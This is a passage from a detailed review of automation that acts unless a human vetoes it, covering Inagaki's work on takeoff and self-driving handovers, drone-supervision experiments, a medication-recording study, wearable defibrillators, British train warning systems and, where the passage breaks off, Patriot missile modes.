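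Better displays could keep more of the decision with the pilot. A conventional display shows "Engine failure", which the pilot must interpret as stop before V1 and go after it. In an experiment reported in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999) found that a display showing "Go" or "Abort" was more effective. But according to Inagaki's later account, decisions were less accurate with the improved display alone than when authority could pass between the human and the computer.

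### Should authority move at all?

Inagaki disagrees with the many designers who hold that a human must always have final authority over automation. The argument comes from mathematical optimisation, where adding a constraint can't improve the best available solution. "The human always decides" and "the computer always decides" are both constraints, and removing them lets the designer choose the human or the computer, whichever is better in each situation.

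That argument is mathematically sound, but it assumes that the designer knows the probabilities and consequences well enough to choose, and that switching authority does no harm. Inagaki acknowledges problems with both assumptions. Computers break down and sensors supply wrong data, so a crew might have to keep watching the computer on top of their other work. People may also misjudge which conditions trigger the switch. If two conditions look almost alike and only one gives the computer authority, a pilot could easily be surprised by who is in charge.

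Letting the human decide when to hand over also has a drawback. Inagaki quotes William Rouse, an early researcher on adaptive automation, who observed that a person with enough attention to instruct an aid could probably do the task without it. The laboratory evidence Inagaki reviews is mixed. In one experiment, people managed resources more efficiently when they could decide when to switch the automation on. Another found that leaving this decision to people might work less well when their workload could change abruptly or unexpectedly. In a third, tired people were less likely to switch the automation on even when they were supposed to. The last two results matter more for emergencies, because emergencies tend to be abrupt and a person who needs help in one may be the least likely to ask for it.

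Moray, Inagaki and Itoh (2000) tested time-critical fault management in an experiment. Inagaki cites it alongside the takeoff work as evidence that the human should have authority in some situations and the computer in others. In *Trust in Situation-Adaptive Automation for Systems Safety* (1999), Itoh, Inagaki and Moray held that safety requires automation that can take over decisions when time is short, but they thought it far from obvious that people would accept it. So they analysed how far their participants trusted it to be effective. A pilot who distrusts the computer may fight it or switch it off beforehand, which would remove the calculated benefit.

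### A fighter that pulls itself up

Some combat aircraft carry automatic ground collision avoidance, which has to work even when the pilot can't respond. When the computer predicts that the aircraft will hit the ground, it gives a "pull-up" warning. The computer doesn't intervene if the pilot pulls up aggressively, but if the pilot doesn't respond, it takes control and flies the recovery.

Airliners have a ground warning system that never takes control. It gives a caution about 40 to 60 seconds before a possible collision and a stronger warning about 20 to 30 seconds before. Warnings that early would be a nuisance in a fighter, whose pilot may be flying low or diving on purpose. A computer that took control 30 seconds before a possible collision would interrupt many manoeuvres the pilot would have completed safely.

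Acting late avoids much of this problem without asking the pilot anything. When several seconds remain, a silent pilot may be waiting for the right moment to pull up. By the last moment when recovery is still possible, a conscious pilot who knew the ground was close would almost certainly have pulled up, so silence is much stronger evidence that something is wrong. But acting this late leaves no time for a veto, and a small error in the aircraft's position or the terrain map could make the recovery too late.

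Inagaki didn't consistently place the system at one level. In 2003 he placed it at Level 6. In 2004 he used it as an example of authority passing to the computer when a critical event occurs, and rated designs of that kind at 6.5 or higher if the computer acts as soon as it detects the event. The level depends on what the pilot can do during the warning. Pulling up makes the computer's recovery unnecessary but doesn't veto it, because the pilot has done what the computer was about to do. If the pilot can also cancel the recovery and continue the dive, the system belongs at the veto level, however short the window; otherwise, 6.5 describes it better.

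A pilot might also be able to override the computer once the recovery has begun. Because the computer has already acted, this is a stop rather than a veto, and it doesn't turn Level 7 into Level 6. But it does give the pilot more control than the wording of Level 7 suggests. An override is useful to a conscious pilot whose computer has misjudged the terrain, and harmless if the pilot has blacked out. It is dangerous if the pilot is disoriented but awake enough to override a correct recovery.

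Some automatic actions hardly need a veto, because the pilot's intention is already clear. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a ground warning by climbing at maximum thrust. They forgot to retract the speed brakes, which they had extended earlier to descend, and the aircraft crashed. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, since it is hard to imagine a pilot wanting maximum thrust and speed brakes together.

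Inagaki is more cautious about airliners' collision avoidance advisories, which pilots carry out themselves. In 2002 two airliners collided over southern Germany after one crew descended against an instruction to climb. He suggested studying a design that would fly the advisory automatically by default but let pilots veto one that was clearly wrong, such as an instruction to descend when the aircraft is already very low. Pilots might be able to veto obvious errors within a few seconds, but they would miss subtle ones.

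### When a car asks the driver to take over

In the cases so far, the computer acts if the human is silent, but a self-driving car may announce that it will stop driving. The 2016 edition of the Society of Automotive Engineers' driving levels describes a Level 3 car that does all the driving but may ask the driver to take over. The driver need not watch the road until asked. In the basic design, the car disengages an appropriate time after asking.

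Inagaki and Sheridan asked what happens if the driver doesn't respond to the car's request. If the car allows ten seconds and then disengages its automation, nobody is driving. Inagaki (2018) calculates in *何のための自動運転？* that a car travelling at 120 kilometres per hour covers 333 metres in those ten seconds. *Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2017) sets out the alternatives, using Sheridan's levels to word the request.

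| Request | If the driver refuses | If the driver is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Basic: take over within ten seconds | No way to refuse | Nobody drives after ten seconds |
| Level 5: take over, and the car will disengage once you have | Same as silence | The car brings itself to a safer state |
| Level 6: take over within ten seconds, or veto | The car brings itself to a safer state | Nobody drives after ten seconds |
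| Level 6.5: take over at once, the car is about to disengage | No way to refuse | Nobody drives, almost immediately |

The safer state might be a stop at the side of the road. Suppose that of 100 drivers asked to take over, 80 do, 12 feel unable to and 8 don't notice the request. The basic design leaves 20 cars with nobody driving. The Level 6 design leaves 8, because the 12 who feel unable to take over can veto the request. The Level 5 design leaves none. Inagaki and Sheridan also ranked Level 5 best, followed by Level 6, the basic design and Level 6.5.

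The same comparison puts a value on the veto. Let V be the share of drivers who veto and N the share who stay silent. If b is the benefit when the car brings itself to safety and c is the cost when nobody drives, then:

value of the veto = V × (b + c)

further gain from Level 5 = N × (b + c)

A veto therefore helps only drivers who notice the request and know they can't cope with it, so it doesn't help a driver who is asleep.

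This ranking depends on equal numbers of drivers taking over under the basic, Level 5 and Level 6 requests. Drivers might respond less often if they know that the car will handle the emergency itself. At Level 5, no car would be left without a driver even then, but the lower response would matter if people handled the emergency better than the car did. The ranking also requires a car that can reach a safer state by itself, which the 2016 definition doesn't require of a Level 3 car. Inagaki and Sheridan therefore argued for changing the definition or adding a level between 3 and 4.

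Drivers can also come to depend on the request itself. A rule for what the car does when the driver doesn't respond won't help if the car fails to make the request. Inagaki tested twenty students with a simulated cruise control that could brake only gently and alerted them when the car ahead braked too hard for it. After seven trials with correct alerts, no alert appeared in the eighth, and the students responded significantly late.

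Even a car that eventually begins its own emergency response may wait too long. Inagaki asks whether it is safe for the car to do nothing effective for ten seconds first. Braking gently during the wait would give the driver more time. In his comparison with Sheridan, this improves the basic and Level 6 requests, but it helps at Level 5 only if the driver is more dependable than the car in an emergency. Otherwise, it encourages the driver, the less capable of the two, to take over.

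*Human-Machine Collaborations for Sensible Automated Driving* (Inagaki, 2016) proposes a car that announces it is switching to emergency mode and does so immediately, without asking the driver. This is level 6.5, and the result no longer depends on whether the driver is listening. However, the car will sometimes stop for no good reason when the driver could have handled the road ahead.

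## What do experiments comparing vetoes with approval and full automation show?

The main experiments offer better evidence about how a veto affects people's awareness and sense of control than about how many mistakes it stops. A fair test of the veto would give three groups the same computer, making the same mistakes, and change only the level of automation: approval for one group, a veto for another and full automation for the third. It would then count the wrong actions that went ahead in each group. The main experiments all depart from this design in some way, and some of their results conflict.

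### Awareness and recovery after a failure

Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested five conditions, including a veto level and full automation. Participants worked on a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes decisions by applying specialists' rules. The system then failed, and participants had to decide for themselves.

Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had over the task. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing, in which people take in the computer's decision instead of working it out themselves.

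A person with a veto has more control than a person without one, so this result gives some reason to expect better awareness and faster recovery at the veto level than under full automation. But the explanation suggests that the difference may be small, because someone who checks a finished proposal is also processing it fairly passively and may be more like a spectator than like someone who chooses the route. A general link between control and awareness across five conditions doesn't establish how much awareness differs between the veto level and full automation.

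Like other experiments on recovery from failure, this one tested a takeover rather than a veto, but its finding about speed still matters because a veto has a deadline. For example, if poor awareness raises a controller's median response time from 8 seconds to 13, the share of responses that meet a 20-second deadline falls from 94% to 76%, even if every response is correct. This assumes the same spread of response times as the earlier calculation of the veto window.

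### Consent and exception with several drones

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared management by consent with management by exception. Participants supervised up to four simulated drones, and the researchers also varied the fidelity of the computer's advice. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent had significant advantages over manual control and produced the best performance and situation awareness. The results for management by exception were mixed. In a second study, by Ruff and other colleagues in 2004, the advantage of consent disappeared.

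The two studies may conflict because they gave each drone a single level of automation for everything it did. Cummings and Mitchell divide controlling a drone into three nested tasks: keeping it in the air, steering it along a route, and managing its mission, which includes cameras and weapons. An operator who must approve every change of course has less attention left for the mission. If a study changes the level of all three tasks at once, a good result for consent on one task might hide a bad result on another.

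A later description of the 2002 study could also mislead readers. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues write that people did better with drones that asked for consent than with manual or "fully autonomous" ones. But they then explain that people at the highest level of automation were only overriding potential actions, which means they had a veto. The 2002 result is therefore evidence that approval can work better than a veto, but it doesn't show whether a veto works better than full automation.

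Rebensky and colleagues suggest that consent did best because manual control did not relieve the workload and the highest level did not keep people involved enough. They also cite the 2002 study's finding that operators may neglect to monitor the drones when other work peaks. This is a particular problem at the veto level, because the computer's choices would go ahead with the least checking when the operator is busiest.

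The advantage of consent may also depend on the small number of drones. In *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army, Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) cite the same study as evidence that operators can supervise fewer vehicles when each one needs more manual work. An operator can manage to approve each action for four drones, but if there were forty, most of them might spend their time waiting for an answer.

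### Weapons that fire unless someone objects

Cummings and Mitchell tried to avoid the problem of mixed tasks by keeping the automation of flying and steering constant and changing only the mission support. Each participant supervised four simulated drones sent to destroy enemy air defences, on a schedule with a narrow time window for each strike. The experiment compared four versions of the software, which correspond roughly to Levels 1, 2, 4 and 6.

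| Version | Display | Who arms and fires | Strikes on wrong targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual (Level 1) | A table of text | The human | More |
| Passive (Level 2) | A colour-coded timeline | The human | Fewer |
| Active (Level 4) | The timeline, with warnings of busy periods and suggested changes | The human | Fewer |
| Super-active (Level 6) | The timeline, with a box announcing each action | The computer, unless the human vetoes | More |

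In the super-active version, a yellow box appeared before the computer armed a weapon and a red one before it fired, up to 30 seconds ahead, so the human had two chances to stop each strike. The simulation ran about four times faster than real time. If the 30 seconds were simulated time, participants had under eight seconds to respond.

The task suited a veto well in one respect, because participants could know something that the computer's firing rules did not cover. The computer fired when a drone was armed, at its assigned target and within the scheduled time, but occasionally a message in a chat window removed a target from the list. Participants had to connect that message with a box that appeared later, beside one of four timelines, while they were replanning routes and answering questions. A longer countdown wouldn't have helped anyone who had missed the message.

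Twelve people took part, three for each version. They were students, officer trainees and serving military personnel, and each had 90 to 120 minutes of training before two half-hour sessions. One session contained 7 unexpected events and the other 13, some bunched within a minute of each other. Across all levels of automation, participants destroyed one wrong target in the lower-workload session and seven in the higher-workload one, a statistically significant difference.

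The differences between versions were not significant, but the experiment was so small that it could have detected only a very large effect. Each version gave participants about fifteen chances in total to hit a removed target, three per person in the harder session and two in the easier one. Even a difference between one mistake in fifteen and five in fifteen would arise by luck about one time in six. The true number of chances was also uncertain, because a participant who never got a drone to the target could not have hit it by mistake.

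Cummings and Mitchell nevertheless interpreted the wrong strikes in the veto group as signs of complacency and automation bias, a failure to look for evidence against what the computer proposes. They may be right, but the group using the manual version also made more of these mistakes than the middle two groups, even though its members had to fire the weapons themselves. The manual group's display was a table of text, so the layout of the information may have mattered as much as who fired the weapons.

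The veto group scored highest on questions about what was currently happening, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Its members had more time to watch the screens because they had fewer actions to carry out. A person with a veto most needs to predict what will happen next, and the group was no better at this, so someone can know more about the present situation and still let a wrong action through.

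The experiment had no fully automatic condition, but its rules allow a rough comparison. A computer that worked alone and ignored the chat messages would have struck every removed target that a drone reached, up to fifteen for a group of three. All four groups together made eight such strikes, so the veto group made fewer than eight. The participants probably prevented some strikes, but not necessarily with the veto, since they could also send a drone elsewhere well before the countdown began. Some drones may also have missed their targets because of poor planning.

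Cummings and Mitchell concluded that letting a computer act unless a human vetoes it might not be feasible where a wrong action would be very harmful, such as releasing a weapon, but might suit reconnaissance better. Their experiment supports this only weakly, though it is sensible advice for a designer who has to decide without better evidence.

### Why did consent come out best in one study and worst in another?

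Cummings and Mitchell also reported that management by consent produced the worst performance of their four versions, the reverse of the 2002 result. The two studies probably tested different things. The version Cummings and Mitchell called consent was the active one, at Level 4. It suggested schedule changes and left the human to arm and fire, so the computer had no pending action for the human to approve.

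Its poor results came mainly from a display feature that highlighted periods when the operator was likely to be overloaded. In response, participants asked for permission to delay strikes. The requests added to their work, and under pressure they treated distant, uncertain warnings as seriously as immediate ones. In the harder session, this group scored significantly lower than the other three, which did not differ from one another.

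The veto version had none of these warnings. It differed from the active version in the task it automated, the advice it gave and the response it needed from the human, so the comparison can't show what would happen if only the default changed. The difference in task therefore explains this conflict better than any general property of consent or vetoes. Reliability could have contributed too, since the 2002 study varied the quality of the advice. The effect of the window's length remains unknown because Cummings and Mitchell tested only one length.

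### When people can choose their own level

The US Air Force continued to test drone operators in a different simulator. In one experiment summarised in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013), participants analysed images among other tasks and could change the level of automation for the image task at any time. At the highest level, they had to respond only to veto the computer's recommendation, while at the medium level the computer needed their consent.

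Highly extraverted participants chose the veto level, and less extraverted ones chose consent. Ruff and Calhoun describe the correlation as very strong. If operators in a real workplace choose their own settings and those who use the veto level miss more errors, the level might be the cause, or people who check less might be more likely to choose it.

In some trials participants chose the level of automation, and in others the computer changed it according to how well they were doing. Participants were slightly better at noticing changes on a separate task when they controlled the level, but they took slightly longer over the images. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that choosing a level may keep people alert but add some work.

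Other experiments in the series varied how many steps the computer performed, not what happened if the human stayed silent, but they are still informative about how people check the computer's work. In an early experiment, participants took longer to plan routes when automation was high because they spent time verifying an aid they knew to be imperfect. In a later one, people working at the higher level missed a route error that followed a run of reliable trials.

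These two results are consistent if people check the computer more when they have recently seen it fail more often. A veto would then work best with a computer that makes frequent mistakes, but such a computer shouldn't be used at all. People cannot be relied on to check even when the computer only gives advice. Chen and colleagues describe a fault-diagnosis experiment in which about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid.

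### Medication records with an undo button

*Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) reports an experiment comparing three versions of a system built to recognise a medicine and record that the user has taken it. In the first, the user started the recognition and confirmed the result before the system recorded it. In the second, the user started the recognition, and the system recorded the result at once but let the user undo the entry. In the third, the system did everything itself and offered no routine undo.

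The first version works at the approval level, and the second is closer to Level 7 with an undo function than to a veto. The third also gives feedback, so it falls short of Level 10. The study therefore shows what people think of being able to correct an automatic action, which is similar to being able to veto one but not the same.

Thirty-two people tried all three versions, using placebos or empty containers, and 27 of them completed every item on the scales for trust and autonomy. The table gives some of their average ratings out of five.

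| Rating | Confirm first | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust and reliance | 3.86 | 4.00 | 3.72 |
| Autonomy and control | 3.86 | 4.01 | 3.14 |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption (higher means more) | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

Seventeen people ranked the undo version first, twelve the confirmation version, and three the fully automatic version. The undo and confirmation versions did not differ significantly in preference or on any rating in the table. People liked the fully automatic version least, even though it had the fewest interruptions. It scored about a point lower than the other two for safety and satisfaction on a five-point scale.

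Some of the gap in how much control people felt they had comes from how the researchers measured it. The questionnaire asked whether people could confirm decisions beforehand and whether they could easily undo them. The fully automatic version allowed neither, so its low score partly restates its design. The ratings of safety and satisfaction don't have this problem. But the fully automatic version also stopped users from starting the recognition themselves, and they may have missed that as much as the undo.

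The study did not test whether people correct the system's mistakes, and a user might like an undo button without ever noticing a wrong entry. You and Zhou used the same recognition process throughout and did not vary its accuracy. In one of the three tasks, the participant deliberately used the wrong container and the system gave a warning, so the computer was checking the human, which is the reverse of a veto.

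In interviews with eleven older adults, You and Zhou found that preferences for automation varied with privacy concerns, confidence with technology, how vulnerable people felt and whether a caregiver was involved. Some did not see full automation as simply a loss of control. Someone who struggles with small buttons may find confirming each pill more of a chore than a form of control.

### Counting the mistakes that people stop

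Ratings are much easier to collect than detection rates. Suppose people stop 70% of wrong actions under one arrangement and 40% under another. A researcher needs about forty wrong actions in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the computer is wrong once in fifty proposals, each condition requires 2,000 proposals, or about 17 hours at two a minute.

Dividing the proposals among many people is a better way to shorten the experiment than making the computer err more often. Participants who see a mistake every few minutes will probably check more carefully than an operator who sees one a month, which would make the veto look more effective than it is. If forty people each handle fifty proposals containing one planted mistake, each condition takes 25 minutes per person. The first mistake will still put some of them on guard for the next condition, which is a reason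 to vary the order of the conditions.

Rebensky and colleagues analysed results from 41 people who supervised several simulated drones on a surveillance mission under manual control, advice, consent and veto, with the order rotated across participants. Because each person worked under all four conditions, differences between people, such as extraversion, matter much less than in an experiment with three people per group. More than half had never operated a drone, so they may not have behaved as trained crews would.

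They could compare a veto with consent but not with full automation, because they left out every level at which the drones would act without a human in the loop. They expected people to supervise such drones for the foreseeable future. That choice is reasonable for a study of teamwork, but without knowing what the drones would have done alone, a researcher can't calculate how much the veto added.

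They also removed six people as outliers, based partly on their trust ratings and partly on how many pictures they took manually, a measure of distrust. Excluding extreme scores is common, but it could distort the results of a study of vetoes. The people who trust a computer least may catch the most errors or block the most correct actions, and researchers can't find out which if they exclude them.

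## How have timed vetoes worked in systems now in use?

Heart patients and train drivers use timed vetoes when a mistake could kill someone, unlike participants in an experiment, who know that a wrong click will hurt nobody. Medical registries and accident inquiries record some of how these vetoes are used. Wearable defibrillators let patients veto shocks, which prevents many unnecessary ones. British train drivers can cancel automatic braking, but they sometimes do it by reflex. The Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, though an official summary leaves it unclear whether either missile crew had a veto.

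| System | Pending action | Notice | Veto window | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wearable defibrillator | Electric shock | Vibration, siren and spoken warning | Roughly 20 to 30 seconds | The patient |
| Automatic Warning System | Emergency braking | Horn in the cab | 2.5 seconds | The driver |
| Patriot in automatic mode | Missile launch | Target on a screen | Depends on the target | The battery's operators |

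In all three, the action goes ahead if nobody responds.

### A shock that a conscious patient can prevent

A wearable defibrillator is a vest for people at temporary risk of sudden cardiac death. Electrodes against the skin monitor the heart, and the vest can deliver a shock if it detects ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, or ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers and stops pumping blood. The shock can save an unconscious patient's life, but a conscious patient is likely to find it painful and traumatic.

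*High Incidence of Inappropriate Alarms in Patients with Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* (Kovacs, Burri and colleagues, 2021) describes how one model, the LifeVest, warns of a shock. It takes 5 or 6 seconds to recognise an abnormal rhythm and another 10 to confirm it. It then vibrates, sounds a loud siren and tells bystanders that a shock is coming. The patient can hold back the shock by pressing response buttons. If the rhythm continues, the vest repeats the alarms.

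The exact length of the veto window is a little uncertain. The earliest possible shock comes 30 seconds after the vest recognises the rhythm, and confirming the rhythm takes 10 of those seconds, which leaves about 20. But Kovacs and colleagues also say the alarm sequence lasts at least 30 seconds. In another group of patients, described in *No beneficial use of the wearable cardioverter defibrillator*, doctors set the response time for the fastest rhythms at 25 seconds. Any of these gives someone who is awake enough time to find a button.

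The patient only has to press a button in that time, not interpret a heart trace. Pressing it shows that the patient is conscious, which is information the vest lacks. A person whose heart has stopped pumping soon loses consciousness, so a patient who doesn't respond may well be unconscious and in need of the shock. An air traffic controller's silence is much weaker evidence that a proposed descent is safe.

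Suppose that 1,000 alarms include 10 for unconscious patients who need a shock. These patients cannot press the buttons, while conscious patients press them 99 times in 100. The vest then delivers about 20 shocks, and half of them are necessary, although only 1% of the alarms were for patients who needed one. If conscious patients responded only nine times in ten, fewer than one shock in ten would be necessary. The design therefore depends on conscious patients almost always responding, including those who are asleep when the siren starts.

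The veto on a wearable defibrillator also depends on nobody but the patient pressing the buttons. If the patient collapsed and a frightened relative pressed them, the device would withhold a shock the patient needed.

Kovacs and colleagues studied 456 Swiss patients, who wore the vest for two months on average. The vests gave 10,653 alarms. In 2,996 of these, the vest detected an abnormal rhythm for at least 30 seconds, long enough to be potentially serious. The researchers reviewed these longer recordings and found ventricular tachycardia or fibrillation in only 111. Most of the others were artefacts, which are false signals from causes such as poor contact between the electrodes and the skin.

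None of these false detections led to a shock. Kovacs and colleagues don't report how often the patient prevented one by pressing a button and how often the false signal cleared by itself, so the registry doesn't give a detection rate for the veto.

*Protected risk stratification with the wearable cardioverter-defibrillator* reports that patients in a European registry, WEARIT-II-EUROPE, held back shocks in 23 episodes of fast heart rhythms that began in the upper chambers, which the vest isn't meant to shock. Two others received a shock for this kind of rhythm. Patients therefore stopped 23 of 25 unnecessary shocks, or 92%. The count is small and leaves out artefacts, but the rate is well above the 70% assumed for the successful air traffic controller in the earlier example.

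The vest's diagnosis was often correct when patients stopped the shock. In the Swiss registry, patients held back the shock in 89 of the 111 real episodes. These patients were awake with a rhythm they could tolerate, at least for the moment, and a conscious person in that state may need a doctor more than an immediate shock. An auditor who looked only at the heart traces might miss this and count all 89 as false vetoes. *Experience With the Wearable Cardioverter-Defibrillator in Patients at High Risk* describes a larger group, in which patients pressed the buttons during 242 episodes of ventricular tachycardia that then stopped without treatment.

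As a further safeguard, the vest repeats its alarm if the rhythm doesn't stop, and the patient must press the buttons again to prevent the shock. A patient who has fainted since the last alarm can't do this, so the vest can still deliver the shock. This solves much of the problem of what happens after a veto, which is harder to solve when two aircraft are converging.

The Heart Failure Optimization study is less reassuring about unnecessary shocks. *Therapy duration and improvement of ventricular function in de novo heart failure* reports that nine of the study's 1,300 patients received shocks they didn't need, five because of a rhythm in the upper chambers of the heart and four because the vest misread the signal. Within 90 days, 24 patients had a sustained dangerous rhythm. Seven of them received a shock, and the others used the buttons to prevent one.

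| Registry | Patients | Dangerous rhythm, shock delivered | Dangerous rhythm, patient held back the shock | Patients shocked unnecessarily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss | 456 | 17 episodes | 89 episodes | 0 |
| WEARIT-II-EUROPE | 781 | 13 episodes | 24 episodes | 2 |
| Heart Failure Optimization | 1,300 | 7 patients | 17 patients | 9 |

In the third study, nine patients received unnecessary shocks and seven received necessary ones, although the first count may cover a longer period. In some of the unnecessary cases, a conscious patient presumably failed to respond in time. The veto reduces unnecessary shocks but does not eliminate them. Because necessary shocks are so rare, the shocks that follow even a few missed alarms make up a large share of the total.

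These registries show what happened with the veto, but none compares the LifeVest with a similar vest that has no buttons. Kovacs and colleagues describe the alarms and buttons as a second safeguard, needed because electrodes on the skin are less reliable than an implant. The veto lets the manufacturer choose a sensitive detector that raises many false alarms, because the patient can stop most of the resulting shocks. A vest without a veto would probably use a stricter test before delivering a shock. To find out how much the veto contributes, researchers would have to compare the LifeVest with the best vest that could work without one.

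The false alarms also burden patients. In the Swiss registry, 49 patients averaged at least one alarm a day. Patients wore the vest for nearly 21 hours a day whether or not they had frequent alarms. Kovacs and colleagues also cite a small study in which 29% of patients feared a shock, and those with frequent alarms were more afraid.

A working veto also doesn't guarantee that the vest saves lives overall. In the VEST trial, which enrolled people with weakened hearts after a heart attack, the vest didn't significantly reduce deaths from abnormal rhythms. *Smart Wearables for Cardiac Monitoring* reports 20 appropriate and 9 inappropriate shocks in the trial, and notes that many participants may not have worn the vest enough to benefit. *Wearing Protection or Wearing Assumptions* reports that only 1.3% of the 1,524 patients assigned a vest received an appropriate shock in about three months.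 When so few patients need a shock, only a very large trial can detect a difference in deaths.

### A brake that drivers cancel by reflex

Britain's Automatic Warning System (AWS) gives people far less time. As a train approaches a signal, magnets on the track trigger a bell in the cab if the signal is green. For any other signal, and for some reductions in the speed limit, a horn sounds, and the emergency brakes come on unless the driver presses a button within 2.5 seconds. After the driver presses the button, a yellow and black disc called the sunflower appears on the desk as a reminder.

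The Automatic Warning System (AWS) fits Level 6, since the train brakes if the driver does not respond to a warning. But a driver who presses the button to cancel the warning is accepting responsibility for controlling the train's speed, and is rarely objecting to a mistake by the equipment. Most warnings call for gentle braking or none at all, so drivers are right to cancel nearly all of them.

The same horn warns train drivers of a red signal, a yellow signal and a temporary speed limit. McLeod, Walker and colleagues, in *Analysing and modelling train driver performance*, quote a railway writer who recalled that nobody had expected a driver to ignore the warning. They also quote an older account that says drivers on busy lines meet one yellow signal after another, so cancelling the horn risks becoming a reflex. Such a reflex would make the few important warnings easy to cancel too.

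In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills asked 277 British drivers whether they had ever cancelled a warning "automatically", and more than half (155) said they had. Most said it had happened only a few times, and about 2% said it happened every day. These figures rely on drivers noticing and remembering something they did without thinking, so the true rate could be higher.

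The same study looked at a small sample of data recorded on board a train. In seven of eleven warnings, the driver was already pressing the button before the horn sounded, apparently after seeing the magnet on the track, and so in effect vetoed the braking before the veto window opened. When drivers waited for the horn, they responded in 0.6 seconds on average.

A driver who responds quickly may still have been thinking, because drivers can often see the signal well before they reach the magnet and may have decided what to do by the time the horn sounds. In five of the eleven cases the driver accelerated, which McLeod and colleagues considered mostly appropriate. But they also describe eye-movement research which found that, at a significant proportion of signals, drivers were looking elsewhere until the horn sounded.

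A collision near Doncaster in July 2022 shows how little the button can reveal about a driver's state of mind. A freight train passed a red signal at 48 mph and hit the back of a stationary train at 28 mph. Neither driver was physically injured. According to *Collision between two freight trains at Loversall Carr Junction, Doncaster* (2023), a report by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, the moving train's driver had lost awareness of the task, probably because of fatigue. The driver had an undiagnosed sleep condition and was near the end of a night shift.

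The driver cancelled all four warnings on the approach to the red signal.

| Signal | Time taken to cancel | The driver's state, according to RAIB |
|---|---|---|
| Double flashing yellow | 0.3 seconds | Aware and alert |
| Flashing yellow | 1.2 seconds | Losing awareness came later |
| Steady yellow | 1.1 seconds | Lost awareness after seeing this signal |
| Red | 0.5 seconds | Possibly responding automatically |

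The driver's fastest response came while he or she was alert, and the next fastest came after the driver had lost awareness. A system that used response times to identify inattentive drivers would have had difficulty identifying this driver. The driver also kept operating a foot pedal designed to stop the train if its driver became incapacitated. RAIB cites research showing that people can prepare a suitable movement in response to speech even while asleep.

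An unconscious heart patient can't press the response buttons, so a press is good evidence that the patient is awake. Pressing the AWS button is much weaker evidence of attention, because a driver can press it out of habit and still miss a red signal. Patients may also press out of habit whenever the siren sounds, but this is nearly always harmless because only a conscious person can do it.

However, cancelling the last warning probably didn't cause the Doncaster collision. The magnet was at the point where the red signal first came into view, and the train was moving at about 24 metres per second. If the driver had ignored the horn, the emergency brakes would have come on about 60 metres past the magnet. The driver braked fully within about 30 metres of it, so the train would not have stopped any sooner if he or she had not cancelled the warning.

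Automatic braking at the previous signal would have begun more than a kilometre earlier. By their own account, the driver was still aware when that warning sounded, and they had good reason to cancel it. But they didn't then register that the signal had stayed at a single yellow, which meant that the next one could be red. They had never had to stop at that one before. The system let the driver veto the automatic braking on the assumption that they would keep paying attention.

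Other inquiries have found a similar pattern. RAIB (2008) listed several likely reasons why a train passed a red signal near Didcot in 2007. They included the driver expecting an earlier signal to clear and cancelling two warnings in quick succession without checking that signal. McLeod and colleagues describe the 1989 Purley crash, in which a driver acknowledged two warnings but didn't brake until it was too late. In incident data from 1996 to 2002, the most common reason British drivers passed a red signal was that they had failed to respond to a caution signal.

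Queensland uses a similar system and has had similar problems. *Design of the automatic warning system (AWS)*, from the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), describes a train that passed a red signal in January 2018. The railway's own investigation concluded that the driver had probably acknowledged the warning unconsciously. If the warning had prompted the driver to brake, the train would probably have stopped before the signal or just beyond it. In a later case, ATSB (2025) repeated its findings that identical warnings for all restricted signals could habituate drivers and that a red signal gave no higher-priority alert.

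An unused veto amounts to full automation, but AWS can fail in the opposite way. If the driver cancels every warning, the computer never brakes, and the system works like Level 4, suggesting caution and leaving the braking to the driver. The detection rate and the false-veto rate in the earlier formula are then both 100%, because the driver stops all automatic braking, whether or not it is necessary.

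The driver's veto may still be much better than no veto, because a railway could hardly run if every yellow signal caused an emergency stop. AWS also protects against a driver who collapses and can't reach the button. But its accident record shows that comparing a veto only with full automation can make the veto look better than it is. For a driver who cancels every warning, a cheaper system with a horn and no automatic brake might do nearly as well.

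One remedy is to make drivers show more understanding before cancelling a warning. McLeod and colleagues mention an experimental version of AWS in which drivers in effect had to identify the colour of the approaching signal. This would have been harder to do by reflex than pressing a single button, and a wrong answer would have revealed a misunderstanding. McLeod and colleagues also recommend removing warnings that call for no action, such as those for speed limits that a train on that route can't exceed.

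Britain's main remedy was to add a second system without a veto. The Train Protection and Warning System applies the emergency brakes if a train passes a red signal fitted with the equipment, and some installations also brake a train that approaches too fast. A light then tells the driver what has happened, which makes this a Level 7 system. In 1999 a driver at Ladbroke Grove acknowledged the AWS warning and then passed a red signal, and 31 people died in the collision. The safety authority then brought the deadline for fitting train protection systems forward to 2003.

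Drivers who are told afterwards can still make mistakes. In one scenario that McLeod and colleagues developed from discussions with drivers, a train passes a red signal and stops automatically. The driver doesn't notice the light, assumes that AWS has malfunctioned, resets the equipment and drives on. The second system doesn't cover every signal. The red signal in the Doncaster collision was exempt because it didn't protect a junction or crossing. RAIB calculated that fitting a speed sensor there would have made the collision less severe but not prevented it.

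### Two aircraft lost to Patriot missiles

The Patriot missile system, which can defend against both aircraft and missiles, has a semi-automatic and an automatic mode, according to a personal history of the system from CNAS (2017), an American think tank. In automatic mode, Patriot can fire unless its operators intervene, as the US Navy's Aegis system can in its similar automatic modes. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to act before Patriot fires, so the human's role is closer to approval.

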